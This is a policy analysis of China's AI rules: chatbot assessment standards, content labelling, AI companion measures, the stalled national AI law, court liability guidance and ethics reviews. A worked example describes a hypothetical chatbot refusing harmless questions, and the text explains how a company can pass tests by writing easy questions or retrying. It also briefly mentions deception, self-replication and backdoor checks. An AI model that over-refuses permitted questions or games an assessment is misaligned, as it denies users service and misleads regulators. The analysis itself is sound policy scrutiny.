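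The 2025 standard moved the figures for the size of the question banks, the sampling of training data and the refusal rates into an appendix marked "for reference". It kept the 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent pass rate for output in the main text. This formally loosens the tests, but a company that wants approval still has good reason to follow the appendix, since the standard describes no other method.

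The earlier document required a company to act, for example by suspending service, when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. The Standardization Administration of China now lets the company set the number, provided it tells users. The standard also drops the requirement to build on a filed foundation model and a check on the supply of chips. New clauses require companies to look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger) and to send safety updates to models that run on a user's own device.

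### A worked example

Suppose a company building a text chatbot called Lantern samples 2,000 pages from each of two possible sources of training data. In a news archive, 60 pages (3 per cent) contain forbidden material, so the company may collect the archive. In a discussion forum, 140 pages (7 per cent) contain such material, so the company must leave the forum out.

Lantern's training data contain 5 million documents after filtering. Reviewers read 4,000 of them and find problems in 120, so 97 per cent qualify, above the required 96. Software scans 500,000 documents and flags 7,500, so 98.5 per cent of those qualify, which also passes.

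Lantern then answers 1,000 questions from the main bank. Reviewers object to 70 answers, so 93 per cent are qualified and the model passes. In the software check, 80 of 1,000 answers fail, so 92 per cent are qualified and the model passes again.

Lantern does less well on the refusal tests. It declines 288 of the 300 questions it should decline, or 96 per cent, but it also declines 24 of the 300 it should answer, including harmless questions about Chinese festivals and emperors. Lantern fails because those 24 refusals amount to 8 per cent, above the limit of 5 per cent.

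The engineers retrain the model to refuse less often, then repeat both refusal tests. It now declines only 12 of the questions it should answer, or 4 per cent. But it also answers two more of the questions it should decline, which lowers its score on that test to 286 out of 300, or 95.3 per cent. Answering another two would have made it fail. A model that cannot distinguish forbidden questions from permitted ones on the same subject will have trouble passing both tests.

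The company writes the test questions, so its score depends heavily on how difficult it makes them. Chance also affects the result. A model that gives qualified answers 89 per cent of the time, just below the limit, would pass a test of 1,000 questions about once in six attempts. The standard does not limit the number of attempts. It recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but does not require new questions for the final assessment. The officials' test accounts are therefore an important check, because the company does not know what the officials will ask.

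The 2025 standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider it unclear how far regulators can enforce its stricter parts in an industry with fierce competition and frequent new models.

### Where the frontier risks went

TC260's document from early 2024 contains one sentence on catastrophic risk, which was unusually direct for a document about chatbots at the time. It tells providers to pay attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that may be able to deceive people or to copy or modify themselves. It also mentions the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

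The self-assessment covers chapters 5 to 8, so it did not test compliance with this sentence, which is in chapter 4, on general provisions. A company did not have to record whether its model could deceive a tester or help someone make a toxin. TC260 also did not define what caution would involve, such as which abilities should delay a launch.

The 2025 standard dropped the sentence and has no clause on deception, self-replication or help with weapons. None of its 31 risks describes them. The closest are the promotion of terrorism, danger to national security and harm to a person's health. A conscientious company might write test questions about weapons under one of these headings, but a company could also fill its quota of 50 questions on terrorism with requests for slogans and recruitment posters. A model that refused those requests could pass even if it gave accurate instructions for culturing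 a dangerous pathogen.

The 2025 standard gives no reason for the omission. TC260 may have dropped the 2024 sentence because an assessment standard works better with requirements that a company can check, and the sentence contained none. By then, TC260 also had another place to address such risks, its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. Whatever the reason, a company preparing its chatbot for approval no longer has to read the warning about these dangers.

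## Rules on AI labels and human-like chatbots

The CAC's approval procedure tests a chatbot's answers before the public can use it. Two later sets of rules cover AI's effects on people who use it or see its output. The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require companies to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video. The measures on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, require companies that offer AI companions to watch for users who become dependent or suicidal. Both turn a general responsibility for safety into features companies must build, such as a caption on a video or a reminder to take a break.

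### Who has to label AI content

On 10 March 2025 an internet user surnamed Xu used an app's AI function to write a story about a top celebrity who had gambled away his fortune abroad. Many readers thought the celebrity was the singer Jay Chou, and his management company had to deny it, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The police traced the story to Xu within four days. That month the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator issued the labelling measures, which are meant to warn readers about such material and make it easier to trace.

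The measures distinguish visible labels from hidden ones. A visible label might be a caption on a video's opening screen or a spoken notice in an audio clip. A hidden label is an entry in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. It identifies the company whose service made the file and gives the content a reference number. The English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) divides the work as follows:

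| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Company whose AI generates the content | Add a hidden label to every file, and a visible label where the content could mislead the public |
| Platform that distributes the content | Check for hidden labels, add a visible notice and record its own name or code in the metadata |
| App store | Ask whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling documents before listing it |
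| User who posts the content | Declare that AI made it and use the platform's labelling function |

Suppose someone generates a video of a flooded street with Jimeng, ByteDance's image and video generator, and posts it on the social network Rednote. Jimeng should have added a caption and a hidden label. Rednote reads the hidden label and tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If the hidden label is missing but the user declares that the video is AI-generated, Rednote tells viewers that it may be. If the user declares nothing either, Rednote has to look for traces of AI generation and, if it finds any, mark the video as suspected AI content.

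A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, adds technical details such as the size of a visible mark on an image. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. But a user can ask the company that generated the content for a copy without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. The company may provide this copy if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must keep a record for at least six months.

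### Sanctions and missing labels

Caixin Global (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu, Douyin and Rednote were among the companies that introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools when the measures took effect. In February 2026, regulators announced penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode (2026).

On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively: Jimeng, the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad) and Maoxiang, an app for chatting with invented characters. According to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026), the CAC said they had violated the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local CAC offices summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Reuters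 noted that the CAC gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell which labels were missing or how severe the penalties were. The labelling measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws.

Two days later the CAC began a four-month campaign against AI disinformation, harm to minors and low-quality "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). By the start of September, authorities had removed or penalised over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps in a national campaign against harmful AI content. These totals cover much more than missing labels and come from OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article.

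People in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), or about 5.5 million a day. The most detailed account of compliance is the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*. In early June 2026, after the CAC's new campaign had started, the study still found many unlabelled videos on Rednote and WeChat that were clearly AI-generated.

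Part of the problem is technical. A screenshot or a change of file format can erase the hidden label, and shops on Taobao sell tools that remove the visible one. Platforms then depend on detection software. Commercial detectors correctly judged 91 per cent of wholly AI-made images, but only 55 per cent of real photographs that AI had partly altered. Detectors also mistake human work for AI output, and some digital artists now stream themselves at work to prove that their pictures are their own. China's labelling standard specifies what a label must look like, but no binding standard sets how accurately a platform must detect unlabelled content.

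Companies also have commercial reasons to do more or less than the rules require. Jimeng gives paying customers images without a visible watermark. This can be legal under the exemption, and reports of the CAC's notice do not link it to the April sanctions. Rednote, whose business depends on contact between real people, dealt with over a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 AI-run accounts. OCPL concludes that regulators tolerate some non-compliance and use campaigns to limit it. That seems fair, since the CAC punished three well-known products while large amounts of unlabelled material stayed online.

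### The rules on AI companions

The measures on human-like interaction cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style, and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. The CAC issued the measures on 10 April 2026 with the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese.

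A company may not design its service to replace social contact or make users addicted. It also may not flatter users so much that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users how long they have been talking. If a user shows signs of dependence, it must prominently notify them that the replies come from AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation without trying to keep them there.

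A company's duties in a crisis depend on how serious the crisis is. If a user's mood swings to an extreme, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly threatens self-harm or suicide, or faces a serious financial loss, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It therefore has to collect these contacts in advance and monitor very private conversations. The measures restrict how it may use those conversations. For example, it needs separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from a chat.

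Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other human-like services. These services must have a minor mode with time limits and reminders of reality, and let guardians receive alerts, block characters and restrict spending.

A company must complete a security assessment when it launches a service or adds human-like functions, when new technology changes the service substantially, or when a risk to national security or the public interest appears. It must also do so once the service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. This requirement does not depend on the public-opinion trigger, so a new companion app needs an assessment even if each user talks only to a machine. The company assesses itself and sends the report to the provincial CAC, which reviews the reports every year and may inspect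 a company on site. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filing.

The report must cover training data, crisis handling, users' ages and the time they spend on the service. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that it has no separate heading for emotional dependence. An official can easily check whether a reminder appears after two hours, but it is much harder to decide when flattery has become excessive, and the company makes that judgement first.

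The CAC had published a draft on 27 December 2025 and taken comments until 25 January. The draft covered emotional interaction in general, but the final text covers only continuous emotional interaction and adds the list of exemptions. It also dropped a duty to have a human take over the conversation in emergencies such as a suicide threat, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. For an app with millions of users, that duty would have required a large trained staff on call. The final text strengthened protections for children and added the ban on virtual partners for minors.

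Penalties begin with warnings and orders to correct the problem. A company that refuses, or whose violation is serious, must stop the service and may also face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, the same range the CAC removed from its generative AI rules in 2023. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine rises to as much as 200,000 yuan, just under US$30,000.

### Psychological harm and political content

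The list of forbidden output still begins with threats to national security, subversion and content against the socialist core values. It then covers encouragement of suicide, verbal abuse and psychological manipulation. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that regulators' concern has shifted from the content itself to the effect of human-like AI on people's minds, behaviour and relationships. The text supports this view if the shift is understood as an addition, since the CAC has kept the political rules and added psychological ones.

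Several experts trace the new concern to events abroad. In an interview for *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026), Yolanda Ma, who studies AI governance, pointed to suicides among young Americans who had used AI companions. Angela Zhang also thought psychological harm in the United States gave Beijing a strong reason to act. Many Chinese users suspect the government acted because it wants women to have children instead of virtual boyfriends. Fu found people who believed this but reported no evidence from officials.

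MIIT has since proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots that addresses the same concern. According to Global Times, the standard would forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence and would let users switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch.

### How ByteDance and Alibaba responded

On 4 July 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance told users that Qwen and Doubao would stop offering custom characters on 15 July, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). Both companies called these popular characters "agents", but they were mostly companions to talk to, not agents that carry out tasks for users. Tencent had already withdrawn a similar feature from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen were the two largest consumer AI apps in China, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, by Just Security's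 figures.

TechNode reported that users could view and save their old chats until 15 October, but the characters stopped answering. A 24-year-old woman told Fu that she had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when she lost him.

The measures had not required ByteDance and Alibaba to remove their human-like agents, since adults may still have virtual partners. Companies had also known the final text for three months. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that the two firms cited uncertainty about the new rules because regulators had not yet published detailed standards. *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (Trivium China, 2026) says Alibaba withdrew its agents until it can work out how to comply. Some users asked why the companies had not verified people's identities instead.

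Withdrawing custom characters from Doubao was the cautious choice for a general assistant, because keeping them might have forced ByteDance to collect ages and emergency contacts from a large share of its users. ByteDance sent people who wanted a companion to Maoxiang, its separate companion app and one of the three products the CAC had punished in April. Analysts told Lv that other firms might also move risky features into separate apps.

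The CAC can therefore get the largest companies to change a product very quickly without a specific ban, because they would rather remove a feature than guess what officials will accept. It is less clear that the rules make users safer. On the day they took effect, Maoxiang's privacy policy still said only that the app "may" ask users to verify their age, and it left minor mode largely to users and guardians to switch on. Just Security, which compared the policy with the measures, adds that children can register with an adult's phone or identity number. Minor mode is strict once it is on, and Beijing Daily found only four characters left in it: three teachers and a homework helper. Smaller companion apps kept running after 15 July, so people who lost their characters on Doubao or Qwen could switch to those.

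The vagueness that made the big companies cautious also lets smaller ones argue that the rules do not apply to them. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for unclear definitions and for leaving regulated companies' position uncertain. They want separate duties for companies that provide a companion directly and those that do so indirectly. They also want a user's mental state to count in determining who needs special protection. The measures give special protection to minors and the elderly, so a lonely, depressed 30-year-old gets only the general safeguards.

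## The AI law that has not been passed

The CAC and other departments wrote the rules on chatbots, labels and companions, and none of those rules covers models that a company keeps to itself. A law passed by the legislature would rank above them and could cover such models. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its agenda in 2023, dropped it in 2025 and promised in May 2026 to speed up "comprehensive" legislation. When the legislature's Standing Committee ended its session on 6 November 2026, it had not taken up a bill.

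### A bill that left the agenda

Each year the State Council publishes a plan of the legislation it means to prepare. The Standing Committee, which passes laws between the full legislature's annual sessions, publishes a plan of its own. The cabinet's wording on AI has changed twice since 2024, while the Standing Committee's has hardly moved:

| Year | State Council plan | Standing Committee plan |
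|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Prepare to submit a draft AI law, as in 2023 | Legislative projects on the sound development of AI |
| 2025 | Advance legislation for the sound development of AI | Departments to research and draft such projects; debate "as appropriate" |
| 2026 | Speed up comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI | As in 2025 |

The 2025 wording could mean one law, several amendments or a set of regulations. Zhang Linghan, the law professor who sees China's AI rules as a series of responses to concrete problems, denied that the change showed a loss of interest. In a May 2025 *Legal Daily* article, partly translated by Geopolitechs (2025), she pointed out that bills often drop out of the annual plans and still become law, as the Stamp Tax Law did. According to AI Safety in China (2025), she expected the government to issue small, targeted regulations before a comprehensive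 law and to add AI clauses to laws it was already revising, for example on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law.

Zhang had led the drafting of a model AI law, so she had a stake in the project. Her examples show that a bill can survive being removed from a plan, but they don't show that this one was making progress. However, in a white paper on national security published the same month, the government also called for faster AI legislation.

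### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025 the Standing Committee added an AI article to an existing law, as Zhang had described. Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and supply data and computing power, in addition to its promises on ethics norms and risk monitoring. The article also promotes the use of AI in cybersecurity.

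The article creates no duty for companies. It belongs to the law's chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do, and AI Safety in China reads it mainly as a policy signal. A developer that never tested a model for dangerous abilities would not breach it. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, rates it more highly, and told *Legal Daily* in July 2026 that the new provisions give trustworthy and controllable AI a solid legal basis. That may be true for regulators, who can cite the article when they write new rules on risk monitoring, but companies would have nothing to obey until such rules appeared.

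Other parts of the revision may matter more to companies for now. Zhao Leji (2026), the Standing Committee's chairman, said in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* that the revision strengthened legal accountability in cybersecurity. The CAC already uses this law to punish AI companies, as it did over three ByteDance products in April 2026.

### The Five-Year Plan and the promises of 2026

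In March 2026 the government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for ministries and local officials until 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counted 30 but also found that AI had become far more prominent.

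The previous plan mentioned safety technology only briefly, while the new one covers safety in several sections. The government promises to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments, improve AI laws and ethics guidelines, and manage risks over a system's whole life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The only specific dangers in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The government also tells officials to explore paths towards artificial general intelligence (the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI), but the plan doesn't link this to any particular danger.

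The plan directs officials and budgets, so a company cannot violate it. Its value for safety depends on the laws and rules that follow, and the legislature was cautious about AI. In his March report, Zhao listed laws that the Standing Committee "will formulate" in 2026, including one on cross-border corruption and one on Antarctica, but for AI he promised only to "strengthen legislative research". AI Safety in China found this wording almost identical to the previous year's and concluded that a comprehensive law was not imminent.

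The cabinet went further two months later. Its plan of 11 May promised comprehensive AI legislation and better laws on data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity and supply chains, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 31 July, NDRC officials repeated the pledge to advance AI legislation, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026).

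On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, announced faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation and on safety standards and ethics guidelines for the whole life of an AI system, Caixin reported the next day. According to the Vietnamese news report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, published by Báo Mới, Wang also said that developers and operators must manage risks more closely and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Transition periods and sandboxes, where companies can try out new technology under relaxed rules and official supervision, would ease the burden.

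If that disclosure duty were binding, it could apply to a developer before its model has any public users, unlike the current chatbot rules. Wang left open whether the disclosure duty would be part of a law, a mandatory standard or a voluntary standard.

Three days later the Standing Committee passed the laws on corruption and Antarctica that Zhao had promised in March. It also ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body China had proposed, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) lists no AI bill among those before the session.

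### What the scholars' drafts would change

Scholars have been more specific than the government. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the work on one early model law, published in 2023, and Zhang Linghan led the work on another, published in 2024.

Zhou's draft would create a national AI office and a "negative list" of higher-risk AI. A company would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, but would only have to register other systems. Companies would therefore need approval for listed systems before launch, whereas they file with the algorithm registry after launch. The draft would also cover research and internal systems, which the CAC exempted from its generative AI rules in 2023. The new office would be companies' main regulator, in place of the CAC and several ministries. Zhang's draft reserves its heavier duties for "critical AI", such as systems used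 in critical infrastructure.

In 2025 the drafters of one expert proposal added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews, according to AI Safety in China. Whistleblowers would be useful to Chinese regulators, who learn most of what they know about a model from the company's own assessment. An employee could tell them, for example, that the company had tested its chatbot with easy questions.

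The drafters are less definite about frontier models. Zhou and Zhang wrote an article in *Science* with colleagues from universities and industry, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. They praised China's rules for exempting research and the open release of models, but said that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and proposed "a more cautious approach" to frontier systems. They also asked Chinese developers to give better evidence of their safety measures. In AI Safety in China's summary of the article, these are recommendations to developers and policymakers, without a capability threshold or required test.

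Zhang has set out in more detail when the developer of an open-source model should escape liability. With her colleague He Jiaxin, she proposed in May 2025 that the developer should:

- make no profit from the model
- publish more than its weights (the trained parameters), including information on data sources and a risk assessment
- build in no backdoors or deceptive behaviour
- monitor misuse and repair faults that users report

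A developer that met the conditions could also skip algorithm registration, since it would already have published the relevant information. The ban on profit could exclude companies that release a model for free and sell access to it as a service. The last condition may be impossible to meet, because a developer cannot monitor or fix copies that other people run on their own computers. AI Safety in China makes a similar objection.

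Quan Heng, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other delegates to the legislature submitted their own proposal for a law in 2025. It would sort AI into prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems that need transparency and low-risk systems, with different rules for each. This resembles the European Union's AI Act. Geopolitechs would be "genuinely surprised" if China adopted a law of that kind.

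Scholars returned to the subject in autumn 2026. AI Safety in China (2026) covered "expert draft AI Laws" on 15 October, and the law school of Zhejiang University and three research institutes issued version 1.0 of a draft that month. Caixin reports that the draft deals with practical disputes, such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible for a language model's mistakes, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence.

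Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Zhou's permits have a very different aim, so a comprehensive law could either reduce the state's checks on AI or add to them.

### Liability without an AI law

China's highest court has started to answer some of the drafters' questions itself. According to National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026), the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance for judges on 7 September 2026, explicitly on the basis that China has no dedicated AI law.

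Unless another law sets a stricter rule, a court can order compensation only if it finds that a developer, provider or user was at fault. The Chinese text of the guidance requires judges to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, and which precautions the company took or could have taken. They must also consider differences between open and closed models, including how far each can be controlled.

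Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a named doctor has lost her licence. If she notifies the provider, proves her identity and supplies preliminary evidence, the provider is liable for the damage unless it promptly stops the chatbot from repeating the claim. Someone who deliberately prompted the chatbot to defame her is also liable. The maker and seller of a defective robot or car can be responsible under product liability for the injuries it causes.

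A court may partly or wholly excuse an open-source developer who gives away a code module and openly describes its functions and safety risks. If a party controls important electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand them over, the judge may assume that the data would have hurt that party's case.

The National Data Administration, which answers to the NDRC, proposed a further concession on 26 November 2026. Its draft opinions would require AI companies to take reasonable measures against output that endangers national security, infringes privacy or copyright, or conflicts with "mainstream values". A company that had taken the measures the law requires could cite them to have its liability reduced or removed, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. The public had until 6 December to comment, according to the law firm Kangxin.

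These rules give companies a reason to take precautions and keep records. But a court acts only after someone has been hurt and has identified a defendant. A company that caused a catastrophe could owe far more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than the size of the harm warrants.

### The case for waiting

Zhi Zhenfeng defends the current approach of making rules for particular uses first and passing a unified law "when conditions are ripe". He told *Legal Daily* that uses of AI differ so much between industries that a law covering all of them might contain little but vague principles. Court cases and local experiments can provide experience in the meantime. He thinks officials need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules work before they legislate. He adds that a law should give prominence to innovation and development.

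Local governments are running many such experiments. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, and by October 2026 at least eight more provinces and cities had drafts in progress, according to the state-run magazine *Liaowang*. The new drafts' titles still promote industry, but their safety rules are firmer than the old ones. Jiangsu's draft, for example, would let patients and borrowers affected by an algorithm's decision demand an easily understood explanation. Hangzhou's would require companies to assess whether their algorithms are fair and explainable. *Liaowang* links the demand for explainable AI to recent disclosures of untrustworthy behaviour by AI agents in training.

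Angela Zhang, who argued that the 2023 measures mainly helped industry, finds a similar logic in the Five-Year Plan, which endorses "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries. In DigiChina's forum, she explains that this means letting innovation proceed and intervening quickly once concrete risks appear. She thinks this tolerance helped China's internet companies grow and now helps its AI companies. But she acknowledges that when the state finally acts, it may act so sharply that it frightens investors, as it did in its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

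Waiting for a problem to appear before writing a rule suits harms that start small. Regulators could do this with face-swapping apps because a few fake videos did limited damage. The approach is poorly suited to a model that could help someone release a pathogen, since the first case might be a catastrophe.

Competition with the United States is another reason for China to wait. Geopolitechs writes that China's approach to AI legislation "has never been purely a legal or technical matter" and has carried geopolitical undertones from the start. Some American companies, in turn, cite the lack of a comprehensive Chinese law when they warn Washington against strict rules, so holding off on regulation in one country can encourage the other to do the same.

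### The case for a law

Quan Heng's group complained that existing laws each deal with a single element of AI, such as data or personal information. It also argued that local rules rank too low to handle technology that operates across regions. The experts and local lawmakers in *Liaowang* reach a similar conclusion from their own drafting. They want national legislation on companies' responsibility, citizens' rights and cross-regional enforcement. They say it should first state that AI is not a legal person and that people bear responsibility for it, then divide that responsibility among those who provide, deploy and use a system.

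Zhi is patient, but he agrees with part of this. Over the next three to five years, he wants the requirements for algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to move from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, which would give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. The fines show why rank matters, since even the highest fine in the CAC's rules on AI companions is trivial for ByteDance.

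Dai Xin, vice dean of Peking University's law school, suggests a way to avoid rigid or empty rules. He told *Legal Daily* that the law should set out the values the whole industry must respect, which bodies decide which matters, and the procedures for deciding them. Technical details could then change without a new law. For frontier models, such a law would at least settle who has the power to demand a test or stop a release.

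### Were the rules loosened for the sake of growth?

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the government became much more cautious about regulation after its early enthusiasm. By this account, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI and kept its influence through TC260's voluntary documents.

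There is good evidence that the state has eased demands on developers. The CAC softened its 2023 measures, and the State Council dropped the draft law two years later. In April 2025 the standards authorities also cut the share of data annotations (labelled examples that teach a model how to respond) reserved for reducing risk, from 30 per cent in a draft to 3 per cent in the final standard. But they added a minimum of 200 examples for each of the 31 risks in the chatbot standard, or 6,200 in all, so a small developer may have gained less than the percentages suggest. The court's leniency towards open-source developers and the data administration's draft also favour developers.

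Regulators were tightening other rules over the same period. They made AI labels compulsory in 2025 and restricted AI companions in 2026. In June 2025 the Shanghai CAC announced action against several generative AI services. Three of them had been ordered to shut down but had gone back online without approval or adequate safeguards. Geopolitechs calls this the first publicly known case in which a Chinese regulator formally penalised domestic companies under the generative AI measures. A year later the financial regulator issued guidance on AI in banking and insurance. According to a digest by the law firm Jincheng Tongda, insurers should have a risk committee approve high-risk uses such as deciding claims, and should let people intervene. In October 2026 MOFCOM proposed restricting exports of the most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control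 over key tech* (2026).

China prioritized development for companies that build and train models or release them openly. It imposed more rules and enforcement on companies that serve the public. ByteDance and Alibaba develop models and also serve the public, so the same company could find it easier to train a model but harder to run a chatbot.

The AI law could fairly be called stalled from May 2025 until spring 2026. It is no longer stalled at the State Council, which has promised faster work, or at the NDRC, which has begun to describe the law's contents. But the Standing Committee still lists the bill among the projects it will debate "as appropriate". A first-reading date in the committee's 2027 plan would be much stronger evidence of progress than another ministry's promise to speed up.

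## Rival ministries and local governments that promote AI

China still has no AI law that covers research, but in April 2026 ten government departments issued measures that require companies to review the ethics of AI projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes the AI industry, leads this review system. Provincial governments, which also want AI companies to grow, organise the outside experts who check the most sensitive projects. The theory of fragmented authoritarianism, which holds that Chinese policy emerges from bargaining among ministries and local governments under a single leadership, helps explain such arrangements.

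### Bargaining below the top leaders

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out the theory in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions, including the long dispute over the Three Gorges dam. They found that many bodies shared authority beneath the top leaders, and that none could push a large project through alone. This was partly because a ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order. If they disagree, they must strike a deal or ask someone above them both to decide. The bargaining continues while officials carry out the policy, since a province can adapt a ministry's plan to its own needs and a city can do the same with the province's plan.

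Officials' incentives make safety regulators' work harder because promotion has long depended partly on economic growth. A mayor can point to the jobs and tax revenue from attracting an AI company but has little to show for preventing an accident.

Andrew Mertha revised the theory in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009). He found that in later disputes over dams, journalists, activists and officials from weaker agencies could also influence decisions by exploiting disagreements inside the state. China's first AI rules fit his version well, because a magazine article and company lobbying both changed the rules' wording.

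Agencies of equal rank can still differ in influence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the Chinese and American agencies that deal with AI, notes that Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, sits on the Party commission above the CAC, so the agency's warnings are likely to reach the top leaders quickly. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier responsible for industry, oversees the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

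### Ethics reviews inside companies

MIIT announced the ethics measures on 3 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The CAC's Party office had helped write the draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final text, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, makes the Ministry of Science and Technology responsible for coordinating research ethics overall and puts MIIT in charge of AI.

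The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They therefore cover some work that the CAC's rules do not. For example, a company whose own engineers use a model to find flaws in software does not have to file anything with the CAC, but it may need an ethics review.

A company that does such work must set up an ethics committee that includes experts in AI technology, its uses, ethics and law. The project leader gives the committee a plan describing the algorithm, the data sources, the tests and the expected users, with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend the meeting. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it.

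The committee considers whether the project benefits people, treats them fairly, protects their privacy, and is controllable, transparent and traceable. It judges controllability by looking at how the system handles extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its basic operation. It also checks that the company has plans for monitoring and emergencies. These questions come closer to addressing loss of control than any of the 31 risks in the chatbot standard. But the measures don't set a minimum standard for approval or name any dangerous ability that would require a committee to reject a project.

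A project whose risks are no greater than those of everyday life can get a lighter review, which needs only two committee members. The committee must normally review an approved project again within 12 months, and can suspend or end it if the risks have changed.

A company whose committee cannot do the work may hire a service centre, which a local government or ministry can set up with an existing organisation. A centre can review projects for some clients and re-examine projects for others, but it cannot do both for the same project. This prevents it from checking its own reviews, though it would still depend on companies for commissions.

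### When outside experts check the committee

After the company's committee has approved a project, outside experts must re-examine it if it involves the development of:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and apps that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

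Companies owned by the central government apply to the ministry responsible for them, while others, such as DeepSeek, apply to their province. According to China Electronics News, the experts examine whether the committee's preliminary opinion follows the rules and is reasonable, and they reply within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion. The measures do not specify what happens if the committee disagrees with the experts. For these projects, the committee must normally repeat its review every six months.

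The model that finds software flaws might fall into the third category if it could act on its own inside a hospital or power network. If it only reported flaws to engineers, the company could argue that the model made no decisions and needed no outside experts. The company's own committee would then be the only check, however skilled the model was at breaking into computers.

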